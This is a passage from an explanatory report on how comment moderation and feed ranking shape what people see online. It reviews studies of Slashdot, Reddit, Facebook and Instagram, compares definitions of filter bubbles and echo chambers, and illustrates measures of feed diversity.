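Slashdot handled noise by keeping every comment and letting users score it from −1 to 5. An ordinary comment started at 1, an anonymous one at 0, and one by an author with an especially good record could start at 2. The site gave users with good records five points at a time, to use within three days. Each point moved a comment up or down by one and came with a label such as "Insightful", "Funny", "Offtopic" or "Troll". Other users then marked samples of these decisions as fair or unfair. Readers could choose the lowest score they wanted to see. By default, the page showed comments that opened a new thread if they scored at least 1, and replies if they scored at least 4.

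Lampe and Resnick found that about one comment in ten ended with a score of 4 or 5, so a reader who set the cut-off at 4 would see about 25 comments on a typical story instead of 257. In two months, 24,069 people made 293,608 scoring decisions, and the users who checked those decisions agreed with 92 per cent of them.

That agreement matters for the case for personal filters. Lampe and Resnick had asked whether people's tastes might differ so much that each reader would need separate recommendations, as in GroupLens, which Resnick had helped to build. On Slashdot, it seems, people mostly agreed about what was worth reading, and one set of scores served nearly everyone. They agreed less about what to push down, as the checkers endorsed 94 per cent of decisions to raise a score but only 77 per cent of decisions to lower one. The checkers belonged to the same community as the people whose decisions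 they checked, so a prejudice that most users shared would have passed as fair. Slashdot's users mainly discussed technology, especially open-source software, and users of a forum about abortion would probably have found it harder to agree on what counts as a troll.

Slashdot's scores could also bury good comments that nobody disliked. Half of the comments on a typical story arrived within 174 minutes, and more than 40 per cent of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to reach it. Moderators changed the score of 59 per cent of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion but only 7 per cent of those in the last fifth. An anonymous reply needed four people to raise its score before readers with the default settings saw it.

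Mistakes were also hard to undo. When at least two-thirds of the checkers called a downgrade unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for comments already at −1 and 57 per cent for comments at 4. Resnick and colleagues had warned of this problem in 1994. Lampe and Resnick proposed a special view for moderators that would keep recent and recently scored comments visible until enough moderators had looked at them.

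Reddit consists of thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own subject and rules. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the score affects how prominently the site displays them. *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021) examined who talked to whom during the 2016 US presidential election. It classed people as supporters of Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton by which candidate's subreddit they posted in. The main Trump subreddit, r/The_Donald, treated disagreement as noise, declaring itself for "Trump Supporters Only" and removing dissenters.

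The researchers then looked at the same people in r/politics, the largest general politics subreddit, where 27,012 Trump supporters and 4,206 Clinton supporters exchanged 716,765 replies in 2016. Clinton supporters sent 72 per cent of their replies to Trump supporters, compared with the 66 per cent expected if side made no difference. Trump supporters sent 38 per cent of theirs to Clinton supporters, compared with an expected 34 per cent. Overall, the odds of a reply crossing between the sides were about 1.2 times what random mixing would produce.

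So the mixed subreddit was not an echo chamber, at least for the people who took part, but most partisans did not. Of the 110,806 Trump supporters the researchers identified, only about a quarter wrote anything in r/politics that year, as did about two-fifths of the 10,240 Clinton supporters. This may partly explain why *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (2019) reached a less optimistic conclusion about the same election. It found that supporters of the two candidates argued directly in r/politics and r/news, but that such exchanges were far from the norm.

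In r/politics, Clinton supporters' comments scored much higher on average than Trump supporters' comments, although the study included more than six times as many Trump supporters. De Francisci Morales and colleagues attribute this to the liberal leaning of the subreddit's users. They did not assess the quality of the comments, so some of the gap could reflect worse writing by Trump supporters. But a downvote, like Farid's tap, can mean either "badly argued" or "I disagree". Where most voters lean one way, downvotes for disagreement push the minority's comments down for everybody.

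Moderators can have a similar effect. In a study of more than a hundred subreddits, Justin Huang and two colleagues found that moderators were more likely to remove comments opposed to their own politics, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media feeds echo chambers*. Readers cannot get round this by changing a setting, whereas Slashdot readers who suspected the moderators could lower the cut-off to −1 and read everything.

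### When people in one thread see different comments

A shared filter can hide a minority's comments from everyone in a forum. A personal filter avoids this, because a comment that Farid hides is still visible to Ellen. But personal filters make conversation harder. Suppose Farid, who has hidden six comments, writes that nobody has given a single good reason to oppose the lane. That is true of the comments he can see. The shopkeeper, who posted her count an hour earlier, will think he is ignoring her or lying, and if she replies, he won't see that either.

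People who can still see each other's comments also lose something. If the shopkeeper has made a mistake in her count, the supporters of the lane are the most likely to find it, and those who share Farid's habits will never look. Ellen may see a reply to a comment but not the comment itself. Farid will tend to overestimate how many neighbours agree with him, because he sees four comments in favour and no objections.

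A shared filter's mistakes are at least public. If a moderator deletes a fair comment, its author and anyone who had read it can protest, and the community can debate the rule. When a personal filter hides a fair comment from one reader, only that reader is affected, and they usually don't know. Slashdot's arrangement was a reasonable compromise, because two people with different cut-offs saw different amounts of the same discussion, but both saw the same scores and could compare.

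IPPR, a British think tank, argues in *Revealed* that today's social media have gone much further. It says feeds have become so personal that users are less likely to see what anyone else is seeing, and that this is fragmenting society. The concern resembles Sunstein's about common experiences. The loss is plausible, but harder to measure than the number of hidden posts.

### What happened when Facebook and Instagram stopped ranking

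Companies rarely switch off ranking for some users and let outsiders study the result, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues reported the experiment in *Science* in 2023. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) summarises it.

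The participants were American Facebook or Instagram users who agreed to answer surveys and share data about their activity. Researchers randomly gave some a chronological feed for three months, while a comparison group kept the ranked one. Meta staff worked on the project, but the company could refuse a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the papers' content.

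People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and engaged less with the posts they saw. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time per day than the average monthly user in the United States, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group (137 minutes against 173, if the average user spends 100). Both groups were heavier users than average, so the results may not hold for someone who looks at Facebook twice a week.

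The table shows how the content changed. The last column applies each change to the average share of the feed, so its figures are approximate.

| Content | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
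| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease | – |

Facebook's ranked feed had about two-fifths less material from untrustworthy sources than its chronological feed, but about three-quarters more uncivil posts. Both kinds of noise made up a small share of either feed. Political posts are not counted as noise here, since some readers want them and others would pay to avoid them. The chronological feed also contained more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which is modest evidence for Pariser's claim that ranking narrows what people see.

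The experiment found no significant effect on political knowledge or political attitudes, including issue polarisation (how far apart people are on policy) and affective polarisation (the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one). Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, offered three possible reasons: three months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, and people have other sources of information. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, added that the participants' friends, families and politicians were still using ranked feeds. The null result is good evidence that a few months without ranking does not make an individual less partisan, but much weaker evidence about the effect of removing ranking for a whole country.

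Iyer, who had worked at Meta for more than four years, and Schroeder also doubted that a chronological feed was a sensible comparison. Facebook's candidate posts include everything from every page and group a person has joined, and the company built up this supply assuming that software would sort it. In date order, people who post constantly crowd out others. If a reader follows 199 accounts that post once a day and one that posts fifty times, that one account fills about a fifth of the feed. Iyer and Schroeder thought that a feed of only friends' original posts would perform very differently. The fall in time spent therefore measures the value of ranking a supply of posts that Facebook had let grow because it could rank them.

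The comparison has another weakness, which *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raised about similar research on X. Ranking rewards some kinds of post, so people learn to write them, and those posts also appear in the chronological feed. Even the participants who saw posts in date order in 2020 were seeing posts that other people had written for a ranked feed.

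In a separate experiment from the same project, researchers used a blunter filter, removing all reshared posts (those one user passes on from another) from some people's Facebook feeds. This cut material from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent and political news by more than half. Those participants ended up knowing less about the news. Guess explained that reshares included misleading posts but even more posts from trustworthy sources, and the filter removed both. Political polarisation did not change significantly either.

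### Time spent and what readers prefer

Time spent on a feed can go up or down when the feed improves, depending on what the reader came for. Companies still tend to treat a fall in use as proof that people dislike the chronological feed. Schoon (2026) reported in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* that Instagram's chief held this opinion of it, at a time when new Australian legislation aimed to let users opt out of ranking. The experiment by Guess and colleagues is some evidence for that opinion, because people do leave a dull feed sooner.

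If a reader wants to find five posts worth reading and spends ten seconds on each post she sees, she needs 50 posts and a little over eight minutes in a chronological feed where one post in ten is worth reading. In a ranked feed where one in four is, she needs 20 posts and a little over three minutes. If she stops at five, the ranked feed cuts her time by more than half. If she keeps reading as long as she finds good posts, she may stay all evening. Someone else may stay all evening to win an argument with a stranger who insulted him. A platform that measures only time spent will count both long sessions as successes and the short one as a failure.

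WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* pointed out that clickbait exists because people click on things that turn out to be worthless. What readers say they want can also differ from what they engage with.

Less engagement can also come with a better spread of attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen on X without ranking. Reposting fell on average but was spread more evenly over the accounts people already followed. The fall fits a real experiment in which a ranked feed raised engagement. The model assumed that users of a chronological feed see only accounts they have reposted before, so it cannot show whether they would miss the strangers that ranking introduces.

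In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a survey from the late summer of 2026, 46 per cent of the Americans surveyed preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred ranked ones. Among the heaviest users, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent preferred ranked ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), reporting on what seems to be the same survey, suggested that heavy users adapt to ranking and even learn to like it.

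It also reported that the preference for chronological order was strongly linked to age, which suggests another explanation. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred ranked feeds by 51 per cent to 30, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57 per cent to 16. If younger people also use social media more, the heaviest users may like ranking because they are young. Or people who like ranked feeds may spend more time on them. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

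The survey also asked about feeds in general, and some respondents may never have used a chronological one for long. Their answers do not conflict with the fall in use that Guess and colleagues measured. Someone might prefer a chronological feed because it is easier to stop reading.

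## What counts as a filter bubble

A chronological feed can be as one-sided as a ranked one. If a reader follows forty accounts that all support her party, a feed in date order will show her only posts from that party's supporters. Some researchers would say she is in a filter bubble, while others would say she cannot be, because no software has predicted what she likes.

The confusion goes back to Pariser's book, where he used the term for several worries at once, as Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*. He warned that filters would feed people their own ideas, strengthen confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes), leave less room for chance discoveries, and favour stories about sex, power and gossip. A feed full of celebrity gossip would support the last worry but would not show whether the first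 was justified.

### Five overlapping terms

A filter bubble, as defined earlier, is a narrowing of the viewpoints a person sees, caused by a personalised filter. Narrowing with another cause does not count, nor does a personalised filter that causes no narrowing.

| Term | What it describes | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | One person sees a narrower range of material | A personalised filter |
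| Echo chamber | Members of a group mostly hear one another's agreeing views | Anything, including their choice of friends |
| Selective exposure | A person tends to choose material they agree with | The person |
| Information cocoon | A person hears only what they choose and what comforts them | The person, in Sunstein's original sense |
| Polarisation | People's opinions, or their feelings about each other's parties, move apart | Many possible causes |

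Unlike an echo chamber or selective exposure, a filter bubble requires software. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Netherlands during "pillarisation", when Catholics commonly read a Catholic newspaper, joined a Catholic sports club and listened to Catholic radio. Later scholars have questioned how rigid the divisions were, but a Dutch Catholic of the time could easily have lived in an echo chamber. He would not necessarily have practised selective exposure, since his parents might have put him there.

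Polarisation can result from a filter bubble, but it can also grow without one. After reading the same report of a strike, one person may be angrier with the union and another with the employer.

Researchers do not consistently distinguish between "filter bubble", "echo chamber" and "information cocoon". According to *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023), media scholars tend to say "echo chamber" where information retrieval specialists say "filter bubble". Sunstein used "information cocoon" mainly for something people create for themselves, but *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) applies it to news recommenders and treats the other two terms as close in meaning.

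The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, uses "echo chamber" in a stricter sense. People in what he calls an epistemic bubble do not hear other voices, while members of an echo chamber hear reasons to distrust those voices. Showing someone an article they haven't seen might burst an epistemic bubble, but a member of an echo chamber has already learned to dismiss the article's author.

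### Who does the filtering

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues distinguish self-selected personalisation, in which people choose material that matches their views, from pre-selected personalisation, in which a website or advertiser chooses for them, often without their knowledge. For example, a man who opposes immigration self-selects if he skips articles about its economic benefits, while a news site pre-selects if it infers his opinion and stops offering him those articles. "Filter bubble" usually refers to pre-selection.

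People can also knowingly choose pre-selection, as when someone opens Facebook because it picks out news of her friends. Another user with an identical feed might think he is seeing everything, in which case he has not chosen the filter. This difference matters for Pariser's complaint that nobody chooses to enter the bubble, but nobody could detect it from the feeds alone.

Clicks also make it harder to separate the filter's effect from the user's choices. *What did you see?* (2018), which tested Google for filter bubbles, did not count sites that a user had clicked on before as part of an algorithmic bubble, because the user had already chosen them. That is a reasonable way to isolate the filter's contribution. But Pariser's second premise is about software that learns from clicks, and a strict version of this rule would attribute much of that process to the user.

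Bruns defines echo chambers and filter bubbles by people's choices, without reference to software. An echo chamber forms when a group of people choose to connect with one another and exclude outsiders, for example by following or befriending. A filter bubble forms when they choose to communicate with one another and exclude outsiders, for example in comments. One advantage is that researchers can check both from records of who follows and answers whom. But a dozen friends who write only to one another on a mailing list would be in a filter bubble, although nothing filters their messages. A woman whose app hid every opposing post would not be in one if she still argued with outsiders in the comments. So researchers cannot use these definitions to test Pariser's third premise, that the filter narrows a feed more than the reader's own choices would.

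Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, separates a technological claim from a societal one, and a person can accept the first while rejecting the second. The technological claim is that each choice affects what a system recommends next, and this feedback narrows the range of content. The societal claim is that the narrowing leaves people without challenging information and drives them apart politically.

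*What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) turned the technological claim into something researchers could test. As quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (Strecker, Bekavac and colleagues, 2025), it defines a filter bubble as a fall over time in the variety of a user's recommendations, "in any dimension of diversity", that results from the choices of those involved in the recommendations. The definition covers topics and sources as well as opinions, and does not mention politics or harm.

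Read literally, the words "over time" exclude feeds that are narrow from the start. If an app asks new users which party they support and fills 95 per cent of their feeds with that party's posts from the first day, variety never falls. Comparing the feed with what the same reader would have seen without the filter would catch this case, but outsiders can rarely see that alternative.

### Objections to the concept, and replies

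Bruns thinks the concept has done more harm than good. Because Pariser never defined it clearly, each research team had to supply its own definition, and a study that found filter bubbles may have measured something different from a study that found none. He also argues that critics mistake ordinary sociability for isolation. People have always used the internet to find others like themselves, and members of vulnerable minorities may depend on one another's support. A real bubble would require people to seek out their own side and also avoid everyone else. Yet people with extreme views often read the mainstream press to see what their enemies are thinking.

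He calls the public alarm a moral panic and asks who benefits from it. If software trapped the voters who left an established party, its politicians need not examine their own failings. That is a fair reason to be suspicious when politicians blame filter bubbles, though they may still be right.

Dahlgren mainly objects to drawing conclusions about society from how the software behaves. He compares the argument to a "motte and bailey", a castle with a pleasant courtyard and a strong tower. The courtyard is the bold claim that filters are polarising society. When critics attack it, the person arguing retreats to the tower, the easily defended claim that two users get different results for the same search, and returns to the courtyard once the critics leave. But differences in search results do not show that society is polarising.

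Dahlgren also draws on decades of research on selective exposure. People prefer information that supports their views, but the average preference is modest, at 0.36 standard deviations in general and 0.46 for political information. The evidence that they avoid challenging information is much weaker. Choices also do not reliably reveal preferences. An atheist may visit a religious website to find arguments to refute, and a filter could wrongly classify them as religious. Dahlgren adds that a person in a bubble on one site can encounter other views elsewhere, and that representative democracy does not require every citizen to follow every issue.

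The modest size of the preference is weaker evidence against the technological claim than it seems, because strict selection can magnify the preference's effect. In the earlier bell-curve model, a bonus of 0.46 leaves opposing posts with about 28 per cent of the feed when the filter shows the top 5 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because preferences measured in experiments may not translate directly into ranking scores. Dahlgren's argument is stronger against the societal claim, which also requires that people have no other sources.

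The concept's defenders mostly concede that it was vague. Michiels and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a testable definition to establish whether filter bubbles exist, where they occur, and what causes them. Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022), in *Through the Newsfeed Glass*, accept that most studies find that people encounter opposing views online, but they keep the concept. They argue that isolation comes from the way people's fixed beliefs interact with a platform's interface, so the bubble is partly "already in your head". This account fits the evidence better than Pariser's, but it gives up his claim that the algorithm itself isolates people.

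Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, propose replacing the term "filter bubble". They suggest measuring what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, then testing whether each affects the next. They insist on including what people think because a narrow feed that influenced nobody would hardly be a problem.

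### One name for three different findings

Albert and colleagues examined what researchers had measured. They searched four databases for research on filter bubbles and personalisation published from 2011 to 2024, and found 626 papers after removing duplicates. They narrowed these to 116 and analysed 40, in four rounds of ten, stopping when further papers added nothing new to their scheme. They then tried the scheme on seven more recent papers and did not need to change it. They chose most of the papers to fill gaps in the scheme, so the sample cannot show how common each kind of study is.

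Three kinds of bubble recur in the research. Some studies look for narrowed recommendations, where a system offers the user less variety. Others look for narrowed behaviour, where the user clicks on, watches or buys a smaller range of things, as in the simulations by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon. A third group looks for reinforced preferences, where the user's own tastes or opinions harden or shift, as in a 2022 study by Gausen and colleagues that compared the effects of four algorithms on users' preferences.

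Reinforced preferences come closest to an echo chamber, and the outcomes may look the same, but the suspected cause is the recommender rather than the user's own choices.

Studies of recommendations, behaviour and opinions can reach different conclusions about the same service. Suppose a news app offers a reader 100 political articles in January, 50 from each side, and she opens 30 from her own side and 20 from the other. In June it still offers 50 from each, but she opens 45 and 5. A survey finds that her opinions have not changed. A study of her behaviour would report a clear bubble, while studies of the recommendations or her opinions would report none. Her own choices are the most likely explanation for the change in her reading, because the app offered the same mixture throughout, but a researcher who had only her clicks could not tell whether she or the app had caused it.

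MovieLens produced different results for recommendations and viewing, but results can also differ within recommendations alone. Michiels and colleagues, in *How should we measure filter bubbles?*, followed real readers of news websites and found a small early fall in the variety of topics recommended to them, but no fall in political variety.

Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election. They used a different measure, an index that combined people's awareness of the algorithm with their impressions of how varied their sources were, how far their feeds confirmed their beliefs, and how they engaged with posts. The largest group was relatively young and knew a lot about the algorithm, but still showed strong confirmation bias. The survey helps show how people experience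 their feeds, but it did not record the feeds, and only 7 per cent of those who opened the questionnaire finished it.

Albert and colleagues also found that researchers in all three kinds of study mostly suspect the algorithm, and give much less attention to page layout, the stock of available items and editors' decisions. A study that varies only the algorithm cannot show whether an autoplay button narrowed what users saw.

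### Five hard cases

The table applies three tests to five feeds. The first column of answers uses the distinction drawn by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, the second uses Bruns's definition, and the third uses the definition by Michiels and colleagues. A filter has made every feed except the chronological one less varied than it used to be.

| Case | Did the system select the posts? | Does the group talk only to itself? | Have recommendations become less varied? |
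|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of hand-picked allies | No | Possibly | No, there are none |
| Football fan's feed | Yes | Probably not | Yes, in topic |
| Half opposing posts, chosen for stupidity | Yes | Not if she argues back | Not by party, but yes by quality of argument |
| Ten outlets with one conclusion | Yes | The feed cannot show this | Not by outlet, but yes by viewpoint |
| Filter removes the side that is wrong | Yes | The feed cannot show this | Yes, in viewpoint |

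A reader who follows only forty accounts that share her views is not in a filter bubble, because she chose them herself. If seeing one side changes opinions, it may change hers just as much as if an algorithm had done the filtering. The cause still matters, because a better ranking of the same forty accounts would not show her other views.

The football fan is in a filter bubble by the definition of Michiels and colleagues, though few people would worry about him. He has lost no political news if he never read any, but if the app used to show him the occasional report on the council's plan to close his library, he has lost the kind of news Pariser feared people would miss. Calling his feed "a bubble in topic" is accurate and leaves open whether it does any harm.

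The hardest case is a left-leaning reader who sees ten posts from the left and ten from the right, where the ten from the right are the silliest of a thousand. Her feed is balanced by party, but she never sees a good conservative argument and comes to think conservatives are fools, which resembles Nguyen's echo chamber more than his epistemic bubble. Figà Talamanca and Arfini argue that even ordinary opposing posts can entrench people's beliefs, because online they lack the social and emotional cues of a conversation. It makes sense to call her feed a filter bubble, because the filter has narrowed the range of opposing arguments she sees, but counting the posts from each side would not reveal it.

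A reader may see ten outlets that all print the same agency report. *What Is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, published by Tech Policy Press, distinguishes variety of sources, viewpoints, topics and formats, and this reader has only variety of sources. She is in a filter bubble if the filter dropped outlets that reached other conclusions. If every outlet in the country agrees, the filter is not responsible, and changing the ranking would not help.

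On some questions one side is wrong. A filter that removes posts claiming that vaccines cause autism creates a bubble by the definition of Michiels and colleagues, because it reduces the variety of viewpoints, but many readers would welcome it. Strecker and colleagues discuss "protective filter bubbles", which people may seek to protect themselves from hate speech or distressing news, and conclude that filter bubbles are not bad in themselves. Bruns recalls a 2004 remark by the writer David Weinberger that the trouble with a mailing list about an alien conspiracy is the belief in the conspiracy, not the echo chamber.

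Somebody has to decide which side is wrong, though, and real disputes mix facts with values. Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question, but whether the state should make vaccination compulsory also depends on values. A filter that treated both kinds of post alike would hide legitimate arguments about compulsory vaccination along with the false claim about autism.

### Three measures that can disagree

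Researchers commonly use three kinds of numerical measures to compare feeds. The simplest is the share of cross-cutting content, which is the fraction of political posts in a feed that come from the side opposite the reader's own.

The entropy of a reader's sources measures how evenly posts are spread over outlets. If *p* is the share of posts from each outlet, then

*entropy = −(sum over outlets of p × log₂ p)*

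A feed that takes every post from one outlet has an entropy of 0 bits. If half the posts come from one outlet, a quarter from another and an eighth from each of two more, the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375, or 1.75 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 3.4, so the feed is about as varied as one divided equally among three or four outlets.

The difference between two readers' feeds is the share of posts in one feed that do not appear in the other. This measure comes closest to Pariser's idea that each person has a private universe of information.

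Grace and Isla are two invented readers who both lean left. Grace's app shows all its users the same eight articles, one from each of eight left-leaning outlets. Isla's app picks different articles for each user. It gives her four from a left-leaning newspaper and four from a right-leaning one, and only two of these eight also reach her right-leaning neighbour Jack.

| Measure | Grace | Isla |
|---|---|---|
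| Share of cross-cutting content | 0% | 50% |
| Entropy of sources | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Difference from a neighbour's feed | 0% | 75% |

Grace has the narrower feed if we measure cross-cutting content, but Isla does if we measure entropy of sources. Isla also seems to be in a private universe if we measure the difference between readers, although she and Jack each see both sides. Grace's feed is completely one-sided, but it isn't a filter bubble, because her app doesn't personalise anything. Like a partisan newspaper, it gives her right-leaning neighbour Hugo the same eight articles, all of which are cross-cutting for him.

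Entropy also depends on how the researcher sorts the posts. Sorting them by political side instead of by outlet gives Grace's feed an entropy of 0 bits and Isla's 1 bit, which reverses their order.

Some studies instead measure the average slant of a feed, including a study of YouTube's recommended videos that Stray and colleagues describe. An average can show which way a feed leans, but not how much it varies. For example, a feed split evenly between the far left and the far right has the same average as one full of centrist posts.

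Any of these numbers also needs a baseline. Suppose 20 per cent of the political posts from the accounts a reader follows are cross-cutting, and her ranked feed shows her 15 per cent. The filter has reduced the share by a quarter compared with those accounts. The share is 70 per cent lower than it would be with an even split between the parties, but most of that gap comes from her choice of accounts. *Measuring Online Social Bubbles* (2015) raises this problem about research on Facebook that used a random selection of news as its baseline, since no real reader may ever have had a feed like that.

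## How one-sided feeds are, and how much of that the filter causes

Most research since 2013 points against Pariser's third premise, that a personalised filter narrows what people see more than their own choices would. Many people do read one-sided political news, but on Facebook, Google and YouTube this seems to come more from their friends, searches and clicks than from the software. The software also suggests friends, pages and groups, though, so it is hard to separate its influence from people's own choices. The main results cover 2013 to 2022, and these services have changed since.

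### How one-sided people's news is

The largest study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), used data on 208 million American Facebook users during the 2020 election. It compared the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with the news that did appear and the news people engaged with. The news differed markedly between liberals and conservatives, and the difference grew at each stage. A substantial part of the news reached only conservatives, and it contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners had identified as misinformation. No comparable part reached only liberals. In a companion study, the median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from cross-cutting ones.

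Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied the web browsing of 1.2 million Americans from March to May 2013. These users had installed the Bing Toolbar, an add-on for Internet Explorer, and had agreed to share their records. The results describe only the roughly 50,000 users who read at least ten serious news articles and two opinion pieces in those three months.

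The researchers scored each of 100 news sites by the estimated share of its readers who voted Republican in the last presidential election. The BBC scored 0.30 and the conservative site Newsmax 0.61. A person's score is the typical score of the sites they read, and segregation is the typical distance between the scores of two people picked at random. Overall segregation was 0.11, the distance between ABC News and Fox News. The table shows segregation by how readers reached an article.

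| Route to the article | Segregation, news reports | Segregation, opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| News aggregator (Google News) | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| The outlet's own site | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media and web email | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Readers who came through search and social media were further apart politically, especially when reading opinion pieces, as Pariser would have predicted. But readers who came through Google News, which also personalised its results, were the closest together.

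Readers who came through search and social media also saw more from the other side than readers who went straight to a news site. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Karim reads only a site that scores 0.45, and Lena reads only one that scores 0.50, so they are 0.05 apart and neither sees the other's site. Then both start getting their news from social media. Three of every four articles Karim reads now come from a site that scores 0.30, and the fourth comes from one that scores 0.60. Lena reads the reverse mixture. Their averages are now 0.375 and 0.525, so they are 0.15 apart, but a quarter of what each reads comes from the site the other reads most.

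In 2013, people went directly to the outlet's own site, rather than through search or social media, for 79 per cent of the news reports and 67 per cent of the opinion pieces they read, and 78 per cent of people got most of their news from a single publication. Outside the political centre, readers got less than 5 per cent of their partisan articles from the opposing side. Much of this narrowness came from habit. Flaxman and colleagues could not tell how much of the extra segregation on social media came from software, from like-minded friends or from readers' clicks. The cause is also hard to identify for search, because people choose their own terms, and "obamacare" may return different results from "health care reform".

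Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, suspected that such studies understated how one-sided news reading is by mixing politics with sport and weather, which give readers little reason to avoid the other side. They collected browsing records from more than 7,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States between March and June 2019, and used software to pick out the political articles. In every country, liberals and conservatives overlapped less in their political news than in their other news. A single camp (left, centre or right) supplied more than three-quarters of the average person's political news. In the United States, the share was more than nine-tenths when the researchers counted only visits of two minutes or longer. American conservatives came closest to being in an echo chamber.

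The same records show that in each country, at least half of the participants did not spend two minutes on any single political article in three months. The data left out phones, television and print, so some of those people may have followed politics elsewhere. Those who relied on television may not have seen a wider range of views, since Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, has reported research that found American television audiences more segregated than online ones.

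According to the John Locke Foundation's *Are Social Media to Blame for Polarization?* (2018), Cristian Vaccari surveyed people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom in 2017. He concluded that social media users were more likely to disagree than agree with the political content they saw, and that they encountered disagreement on social media much more often than in face-to-face conversation. Mangold and colleagues cite recent evidence that search engines and social media tend to increase the amount and variety of news people see.

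Vaccari's result seems to conflict with the Facebook figures, in which like-minded content outweighs cross-cutting content by more than three to one. However, people can disagree with posts from their own side, and they may remember a post that annoyed them better than posts they agreed with. Mangold and colleagues also point out that people are known to overstate how much news they read. Surveys that compare users with non-users can also mislead because people who are keen on politics may both use social media more and read more newspapers.

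### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook, 2014–15

To measure how much the filter adds to a feed's one-sidedness, researchers need to know what a reader could have seen as well as what they did see. Facebook has records of both. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked for the company, used its data from 7 July 2014 to 7 January 2015 in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015). They studied 10.1 million American users who stated a political affiliation on their profiles.

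"Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook" covered only links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and scored each story by the average politics of the people who shared it. A story shared mostly by conservatives therefore counted as cross-cutting for a liberal, whatever its content. The study then tracked which stories users' friends shared, which of those appeared in users' feeds, and which ones users clicked.

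| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of what friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Ranking: reduced chance of seeing a cross-cutting story | 8% | 5% |
| Clicking: reduced chance of opening a cross-cutting story | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows compare the chance of seeing or opening a cross-cutting story with the chance for an agreeing one, so the 8 per cent is a relative reduction, not a drop of eight percentage points. If a liberal's friends post 100 stories, of which 24 are cross-cutting and the rest are counted as agreeing, ranking lowers the cross-cutting share from 24 per cent to about 22.5 per cent, and her clicks lower it to about 21.5 per cent. For a conservative, ranking lowers the share from 35 per cent to about 34 per cent, and clicks lower it to about 30 per cent.

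These numbers are often misquoted. Even the short summary that *Science* printed with the paper gave 15 per cent for ranking and 70 per cent for clicking, which do not match the paper's results.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited cross-cutting news more than the algorithm did. The figures for conservatives support this, since their choices about what to click removed over three times as much as ranking did. For liberals, ranking removed slightly more than clicking choices did, so the conclusion holds only if choosing friends counts as an individual choice. Friends account for nearly all of the fall in liberals' share of cross-cutting news from 45 per cent.

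Ranking did little partly because the feed was not very selective. Users saw about one in four of the hard-news stories their friends had shared (903 million of 3.8 billion). In the bell-curve model from earlier in this report, a bonus of only about 0.06 for agreeing stories would reproduce the 8 per cent loss for liberals. With the same bonus, the loss would be nearly twice as large in a feed that showed one story in a hundred. The small effect in 2014 is therefore weak evidence that ranking has a small effect on a feed with a much larger pool.

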